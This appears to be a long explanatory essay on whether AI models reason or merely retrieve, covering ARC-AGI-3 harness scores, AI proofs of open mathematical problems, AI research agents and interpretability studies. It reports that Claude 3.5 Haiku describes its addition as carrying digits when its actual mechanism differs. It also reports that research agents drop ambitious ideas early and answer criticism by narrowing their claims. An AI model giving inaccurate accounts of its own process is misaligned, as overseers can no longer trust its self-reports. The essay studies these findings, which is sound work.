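OpenAI instead attributed low scores to the original harness, which discarded the private reasoning its models write before each reply. After each action, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames.

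OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. News reports compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the semi-private games, which are harder.

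This objection also affects the analysis of the earlier failures. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect, then kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing, guessing Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A player who forgot its reasoning after every move might well do the same. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for the failures of Opus 4.7, which tended to settle on one wrong theory and stick to it.

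ARC Prize kept the harness simple because it had concluded that harnesses built around particular games help with the games their builders have seen and not with new ones. Before the launch, it paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. This example is less clear-cut than the conclusion, because neither game was among the three and the harness still helped with one of them.

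Retaining a model's reasoning is also different from giving it a strategy for these particular games. Chollet accepted this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, saying that settings are acceptable if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. Different settings for different providers might make comparisons less equal, but he would accept that if the settings and costs were clear.

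ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for GPT-6 Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
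|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort makes almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. It matters a great deal with the Standard harness, but there no reasoning scores twice as high as a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, the Standard harness largely measures whether a model writes down what it will need later. In the top row, reasoning is switched off, so the model should have none to retain. This suggests that retained reasoning isn't the only cause of the increase between harnesses. Better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the increase in that row.

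Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that Astra's 99.9% relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use. That's a good reason not to compare that score with another company's Standard score. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparisons between companies, and also thinks that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that harness.

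The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a person remembers what they were thinking one move ago. Memory also doesn't solve part of the puzzle for the model, as code arguably did for GPT-4 by turning shuffled letters into numbers. Astra still had to discover the controls and the goal by itself.

### Compact rules and fewer moves

Astra's notes look very different from the earlier models' talk of Tetris. Under the Standard harness, it recorded objects, positions and effects in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn number, the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Others list the coordinates of each control with its effect, or a sequence of changes to make.

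In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it carried its theory about teleporting into the next level.

ARC Prize selected these examples and doesn't report how typical they are. A model's notes, like its chains of thought, may also influence its behaviour less than they appear to. But the number of actions provides separate evidence, because a player with a wrong theory wastes many of them. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out people who never completed the level.

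Even so, people had little reason to save moves. ARC Prize paid its testers a fee for the session and $5 for each game they finished, so an extra click lost them only a moment. Astra used few moves, but its 55 games at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 each, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human tester before bonuses.

Chollet's definition is about how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Counting actions is a sensible way to measure that within a game, but the count leaves out any experience the model had before the game began.

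### Training on similar games

A model that had practised on ten thousand home-made games in this format would get the same credit for a quick win as one that had never seen the format, even though practice might explain its win.

Claude Opus 5 was the first model to raise this suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic hasn't explained the jump from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 30.16% for Opus 5. The company could have trained the model on similar puzzles and rewarded it for exploring, finding rules and correcting its mistakes, but no public evidence shows that it did.

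Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, offers an outside check. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than learned the rules by playing. When another game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre.

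Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game may be an accident. Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it scores far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less.

The size of the two gains is weak evidence because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency ratio. A model that cuts its actions from four times the human number to twice the human number quadruples its score, from 6.25% to 25%. The same progress could produce a much smaller gain under a different formula. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar mechanics is stronger evidence, but it is based on very few games.

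Private test sets rule out some of these explanations. If a game has never been public, a model can't have memorised its solution from the web, and nobody can have built a harness around it. The designers also deliberately gave the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones, so practising the 25 public games should help less than practising the older grid puzzles would have.

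But a private set can't stop a developer from building thousands of games with the same grid, keys and starting assumptions about objects and space. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and says it will try to discount scores that result from it. It can do so when a public harness contains ARC-AGI-3 strategies, but it can't see the training data of commercial models. It tests these models through their developers' servers, so every test sends the semi-private games to the developer. ARC Prize acknowledges a small risk of leaks, and Astra's 99.9% comes from the semi-private set.

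The fully private games avoid that risk, but ARC Prize reserves them for a competition whose entrants build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The first milestone prize for 2026, covering entries up to the end of June, went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). Systems built for ARC-AGI-3 can't show how a general-purpose model handles a format it wasn't prepared for.

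Many human testers will also have had practice from years of playing video games, which goes beyond the shared core knowledge that Chollet's test allows for. So if Astra did train on similar games, its results would still show that it can work out new rules within a familiar kind of game, which retrieval or a fixed shortcut could not do. They would be weaker evidence that it could do the same in a format it had never practised.

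The games also can't test whether a model can invent a method. Their designers built them from familiar ideas about objects, space and simple physics, and made sure ordinary people could finish them, usually within minutes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside the games.

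## Open problems in mathematics and science

People had finished every ARC-AGI-3 game before any model tried it, but an open problem in mathematics has no known solution for a model to have memorised. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that success on open problems is also a direct measure of whether AI can extend a field. Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists the problems posed by the prolific 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős.

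But only the answer to an open problem has to be new. The method may already be in the literature, and so may a solution that everyone has overlooked.

### Overlooked solutions and unreported failures

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to Smithsonian Magazine, GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. Bloom explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. The literature search was useful, but such a search is close to pure retrieval.

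A model can also borrow only part of a solution. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of GPT-6 Astra had produced results on ten problems in mathematics and computer science. It said at first that there had been no progress on the main result for any of them for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it.

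A list of successes also leaves out the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, but Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent money on without success. A model that solves ten problems out of ten is very different from one that solves ten out of a thousand, yet both could lead to the same announcement. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes the same complaint about most of the public evidence and adds that companies often don't disclose how much human help a model had.

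Checking a proof has become easier. Mathematicians can write it in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Nobody then has to trust the model, as SiliconANGLE (2026) puts it, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. One involved the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

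### A proof about loops in a network

OpenAI's July 2026 proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is a good case to examine because it is short and well checked. In *The cycle double cover theorem*, a guest post for the Matroid Union blog, Carmesin confirms that the proof is correct and reports several independent Lean versions, one of which he helped write.

The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, can be described using a network of towns joined by roads. A road is a bridge if closing it would cut one part of the network off from another. The conjecture says that in any network without bridges, you can choose a list of closed loops so that every road lies on exactly two of them. For the edges of a cube, the loops are the borders of the six faces, because every edge lies between two faces. The same method works for any bridgeless network that can be drawn on paper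 without crossings, but other networks have no such ready-made faces.

Mathematicians already knew two of the steps in OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*. First, it is enough to prove the claim for networks where exactly three roads meet at every town. Second, in the 1970s François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick independently showed how to label the roads of a bridgeless network with strings of three binary digits, so that no road gets 000 and the labels at each town add up to 000. The addition goes digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so three roads that meet could have the labels 100, 010 and 110.

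The proof then replaces each label with a pair of strings. Any string that appears at a town must appear on exactly two of its three roads. If the whole network can be labelled this way, the conjecture follows. Suppose you follow the roads that carry one string, such as 100. At each town, exactly one other road carries 100, so you can always continue, and you eventually return to the start. The same is true of all eight strings. Each road carries two strings, so it lies on exactly two loops.

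It is easy to find suitable pairs for a single town:

| Road | Label | Pair | Same pair after adding 001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 000 and 100 | 001 and 101 |
| B | 010 | 100 and 110 | 101 and 111 |
| C | 110 | 000 and 110 | 001 and 111 |

In each pair, the two strings differ by the road's label. The difficulty is that the towns at the two ends of a road may give it different pairs. As the last column shows, a town can add one string to all its pairs without breaking the rule. This may fix a mismatch on one road, but it also changes the pairs on the town's other two roads. The problem is to choose a string for each town to add so that both ends of every road agree, which amounts to solving a large set of simultaneous equations in 0s and 1s.

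Such equations have no solution only if some of them add up to the contradiction 0 = 1. The proof shows that whenever adding equations cancels the unknowns, leaving 0 on the left, the right-hand side counts certain roads twice, once from each end. The right-hand side is therefore even, and every even number is 0 in this arithmetic. The sum is always 0 = 0, so the equations have a solution.

#### How original was it?

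Nobody had previously shown that the towns can always be made to agree. But Bloom traces the core ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI doesn't cite. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he calls the proof very nice and says it "could have been discovered in the 1980s". He suspects people tried the natural way of labelling the roads, saw it fail and gave up, whereas the model kept trying small variations.

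GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was prompted to show this kind of persistence. Its instructions were to assume that a proof existed, not to settle for partial results, and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Up to 64 sub-agents worked in parallel, most without knowing which approach looked best, and others searched for errors. They finished in under an hour. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests another reason why people missed the proof: experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

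The proof therefore combines known methods in a new way, with perhaps one new twist. The model could not have retrieved it, because there was no earlier proof to retrieve. So far, the proof does not appear to introduce a powerful new technique. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) lists related conjectures that remain open. For example, mathematicians believe that five sets of loops are enough, but the proof uses up to eight, one for each string.

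Another OpenAI result has a better claim to originality. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians came to believe that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of better arrangements. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Outside experts checked the proof, but according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, they saw only an edited version of the model's chain of thought. That makes it hard to know how the model connected the two fields.

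### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Measuring a success rate requires choosing the problems before the models try them. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 65 he considered most interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom turned these into 68 conjectures in Lean. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It worked without internet access or human guidance, but it could run code and consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It had to submit a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A separate program checked that the submission proved exactly the right statement and used no extra assumptions.

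A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different harness. These don't count towards its score, but they brought the total to five:

| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
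| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Sets in which all sums are different | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Trees inside larger graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 126 is about the primes that divide the sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers. For example, the set 1, 2, 4 gives the sums 3, 5 and 6, which are divisible by the primes 2, 3 and 5. Erdős wanted to know how slowly the number of these primes can grow as the set gets larger. In the 1930s he and Paul Turán had shown that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the set's size. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of the set's size, which is far more than Erdős had asked for.

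#### What the rates add

The main run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each of the five problems. These figures include the cost of failed attempts, which the prices in the table exclude.

The repeated attempts also show that success depended heavily on the problem. Astra solved problem 74 every time, yet 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. This pattern would be almost impossible if Astra had the same chance of solving every problem. So a 3% score means that Astra can solve a few of the open problems, not that it has a 3% chance on each one. Bloom didn't know in advance which ones it could solve.

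The difference between two and zero is too small to rank the models by score alone. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, and each of the other models failed on both, so its advantage on those two problems is probably real.

Astra also solved some problems in more than one way. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its four proofs of problem 126 contain three different arguments, and its six disproofs of problem 74 also contain three. They warn that it is hard to say when two proofs are really different. Still, a model repeating a forgotten proof from its training data would more likely have given the same argument each time.

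The failures are harder to interpret because the model had to write its proof in Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the unit-distance proof takes 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model could therefore find a good argument and run out of money while formalising it. The Lean requirement favours elementary proofs, and both solutions in the main run were elementary. The trial may underestimate how well Astra can use advanced theory.

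A project called First Proof found a much higher success rate. Working mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never published, and expert referees marked the answers without knowing who had written them. Four AI systems took part, using models available in May 2026. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. These answers were also missing from the training data. But specialists had already found a short proof for every problem, while most Erdős problems on Bloom's list had resisted decades of work. A problem's difficulty evidently matters at least as much as whether its answer is new.

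### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay from the following month, says the release shocked even the most adamant sceptics about AI in mathematics, and that one of the author's colleagues thought they had chosen a good time to retire.

Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, which anyone can run to check. Some solve problems on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. Bloom had fixed his list beforehand, so the release's success rate on it was at most roughly a quarter by then, although nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the problems the company tried or how much it spent.

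Expert review takes much longer. First Proof needed a pool of 30 referees for 39 submissions, and OpenAI's release is more than 18 times as large. Tao had warned in August that AI-generated proofs would accumulate faster than mathematicians could check and absorb them. A Lean proof removes doubts about correctness, but specialists still have to work out which of its ideas are new.

Until someone checks the manuscripts without Lean proofs, only OpenAI vouches for them. The company says they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). OpenAI used the same unreleased model for its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That claim should also count as the company's assertion until specialists or a public Lean proof confirm it.

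### Science without a proof checker

In the natural sciences, it can be difficult to establish what a model contributed. According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the key ideas could have come from its unpublished findings, so a search of the published literature wouldn't settle how much of the discovery was Claude's. Someone would have to compare what the researchers gave Claude with what Claude produced.

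Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, controlled this much more closely. They gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI, but not the papers' findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed in kind. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with extra-high reasoning effort. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission.

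They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in mainly to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests. One tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which a reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

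The agents also made poor use of good criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, though both had more than half of their model budget left.

This is almost the opposite of the persistence that Bloom saw in the cycle double cover proof. The difference may be due to the task. The prompt for the proof specified the theorem and ruled out partial results, so the agents could tell whether they had finished, whereas the research agents had to decide whether a negative result was convincing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a long period of exploration, but the agents cut it short, so instructions alone were not enough.

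Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's Codex harness, produced nearly all the same failures. A fault in one model or harness is therefore a less likely explanation, but later models may do better.

The results don't clearly show that the agents lacked new ideas. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, and the paper on personas scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark in any category. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to abandon an approach.

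### Recombining ideas and inventing concepts

A critic who accepts the mathematical results can still make the more modest claim that models do only what the historian Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", which is solving puzzles within an accepted framework. On this view, models sometimes do this very well, but they don't originate the concepts that make new frameworks possible.

The cycle double cover proof fits this claim, and so does Astra's disproof of problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Astra built its counterexample from a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular arrangements of points in space) and found this more natural. A person therefore supplied the more illuminating concept, although lattices were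 not new.

Almost any new concept can look like a combination of older ones in hindsight, so critics need to say beforehand what result would count against their view. Otherwise, they can redescribe every success in this way. One reasonable criterion is whether a model introduces a definition that experts can't find in earlier work and that mathematicians go on to use for problems it wasn't made for. The last condition matters most, because a model can easily coin a term that nobody needs.

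It is too early to judge by this standard. Tao says a result enters the textbooks only after mathematicians have restated it, found the right proof and connected it to related results, which is the slowest stage. Quanta Magazine dates the first historically significant AI proof to May 2026, so concepts from later that year are unlikely to be in general use by December. Bloom also thinks Astra's proof of problem 571, the most difficult of the five, will take some time to understand, so it could already contain a new idea.

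The claim also needs a human comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, whoever finds them. Most mathematicians never introduce a concept that changes their field. If models don't either, they differ in that respect from a few exceptional people, but not from everyone else.

A quicker test would evaluate the questions that models generate. Bloom's list measures the ability to solve problems, not find them, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Bloom and Adamczewski, says that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Researchers could mix conjectures from models with conjectures from mathematicians, hide who wrote them, and ask specialists which are worth pursuing. If the models' conjectures led to new theory about as often as the mathematicians' did, that would count against the fallback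 claim.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a more radical proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. He calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. A theorem prover would have to decide whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true, given only its elementary statement and no outside data or theory. The original conjecture, from 1916, limits the size of certain whole numbers. Pierre Deligne completed its proof in 1974 using a large body of geometry that didn't exist when Ramanujan wrote.

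No current commercial model could take this test fairly, because its training data surely includes Deligne's work. A prover built from scratch could take it. To succeed, it would have to develop the necessary concepts or find a simpler route that everyone else had missed. A failure would be much less informative, because mathematicians needed 58 years to find a proof.

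## What the network computes when it reasons

A memorised proof and a worked-out one can look identical, and a model's written steps may not be what produced its answer. But anyone with a network's weights can record every number it computes, change some of those numbers and run it again.

Researchers first look for a component whose activity tracks some feature of the input. A component can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use, so they then alter the component and check whether the network's answer changes as they predicted. They may silence the component (ablation) or replace its activity with what it had on a different input (patching).

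In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model without a reasoning mode. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a phrase it could have memorised. The researchers found features for Texas that became active as a step between Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed these and activated the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised phrase about Dallas can't explain. They also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two-step route.

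Their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Addition as rotation

The clearest example of a general procedure is the one Millière and Rathkopf cite for clock arithmetic, or modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do this kind of addition with 113 numbers instead of 12, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

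It had learned to treat each number as an angle. For two numbers a and b, it computes the sine and cosine of each angle separately, then combines them with the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

where w sets how far each step turns. On the ordinary clock, w is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or 2 o'clock.

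To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which is highest when c is the correct answer. With 113 numbers and one small step per number, the runner-up would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of w. If each step turns 40/113 of a circle, the same neighbour scores about −0.61. Such networks use between three and eight of these frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

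Nanda and colleagues confirmed the procedure by ablating parts of it, and also tracked how it developed. The network first memorised its training sums and failed on others, then much later began to solve new ones, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The rotation method had been growing gradually before the scores on new sums jumped, so for a time the network contained both the method and the memorised answers, although its test score reflected only memorisation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes the memorised answers as noise that interfered with the general method until training removed them.

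The network did only this one task, though, and changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism for it.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four non-reasoning models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps.

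Nikankin and colleagues found the parts of the network that mattered by patching in activity from other sums, such as 21 + 17. In Llama3-8B, these parts preserved 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced all other activity with its average. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the layers that produce the answer.

Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely. Others respond when one of the two numbers falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, several neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and their combined effect produces the answer, which no single neuron computes. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognisable type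 of rule.

The bag of heuristics doesn't retrieve memorized answers, since there are about half a million subtractions with whole numbers up to 1,000 and no negative answers, far more than 3,200 neurons could store one by one. It also isn't the column method taught in school, and it doesn't ensure correct answers beyond the range of numbers that the neurons cover. A model that writes out its steps can get around this limit, because each step of column subtraction involves only small numbers, which the heuristics handle well.

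Lindsey and colleagues found a more orderly arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One path estimates the sum by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get roughly 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the stored fact that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the combination is always right if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The procedure is valid and combines an approximation with a memorised table, the same one people memorise for single digits.

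When asked how it got 95, however, the model said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no such process. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition separately.

The model also used its stored fact about 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. The same feature became active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, so the year should be 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. The feature is a single entry in a lookup table, which is about as close to memory as a component can get, but the model applied it without being asked for a sum.

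### Variables that can stand for any word

Rules about sums can refer to particular numbers, but a rule such as "the third word repeats the first" has to work for words that have never appeared together. A network therefore needs some way to represent "the first word", whichever word that is.

Yang and colleagues looked for such variables in Llama3-70B. They gave it two examples of a pattern and the start of a third, such as *lamp river lamp*, *coin moss coin*, *tiger soap*. The next word should be *tiger*, because the pattern is ABA. If the examples had been *lamp river river* and *coin moss moss*, the pattern would be ABB and the next word should be *soap*. With randomly chosen words, the model was right 95% of the time.

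They traced the work to three groups of attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier words to the current one:

- Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- Heads in the middle layers work out from those marks whether an A or a B comes next.
- Heads in the later layers find the word that fills that role in the unfinished example.

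Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as *lamp river lamp* and *river lamp lamp* to separate a word's role from the word itself. The final word is the same, but it is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. Patching the early or middle heads from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the other rule's answer. As the researchers removed the most important heads of any group, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. Removing less important heads from the same layers had no such effect until almost all the heads were gone.

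This is direct evidence against the view that the model only retrieves similar text. However, the variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads kept traces of the specific words. Yang and colleagues think this may be why models reason better about some subjects than others. The task is also very simple, and the study can't show how much of the model's other reasoning uses these heads.

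A follow-up, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026), examined when such variables form by training small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. Li and Webb then replaced the internal mark for A with the one for B, or the reverse, and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer. This "flip rate" was near 0% after training on 200 different examples and 100% after 100,000.

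In another experiment, some words appeared only as A or only as B during training, so a network could do well by learning each word's role. All the networks scored close to 100% on new problems of the kind they had trained on. But the flip rate under the intervention fell from 98% when no words had fixed roles to almost 0% when all of them did.

Li and Webb also reversed the roles of the words at test time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed if every word had kept the same role throughout training, while networks with larger vocabularies still passed. A network may therefore have a general solution that the flip rate doesn't detect. Some networks with small vocabularies started with a solution based on word statistics and developed abstract variables only after much more training, as in grokking.

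The variety of the training data mattered far more than the design of the network, and even networks without attention developed the variables. These small networks used only part of Llama's method. They selected the right word by rotating internal values, whereas Llama uses its middle and later heads.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

If varied data favours general solutions, a network trained on data that a shortcut can handle may learn the shortcut instead. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, including in systems that were not in its training data.

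To test whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravity, the researchers trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force at each point of an orbit. Under Newton's law, the pull between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that already represented this law should have needed few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly. Instead, its predictions were poor, and they followed a meaningless formula that changed with the slice of data.

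This kind of test examines how a network generalises from a few examples, rather than looking at its individual components. A few examples always allow many generalisations, so the one a network makes shows what it treats as alike. For the board game Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave networks small tasks whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same position should then get the same answer, and sequences that lead to different positions should usually get different ones. The networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is what they had needed to predict moves.

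The planetary result has a similar explanation. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a simple curve around the sun. Johannes Kepler described those curves accurately decades before Newton explained them, and the network's training never required more than such a description. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravity didn't emerge even with 20 billion tokens of the same kind of data.

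The experiment therefore shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent world model. It can't show that networks are unable to learn one, and it reveals little about a language model trained on physics textbooks, since this network was trained only on coordinates.

### Words the model doesn't write

Work on larger commercial models is less detailed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied models including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, they looked for a pattern of internal activity that, on average across a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to use that word later. They call the set of these patterns the J-space.

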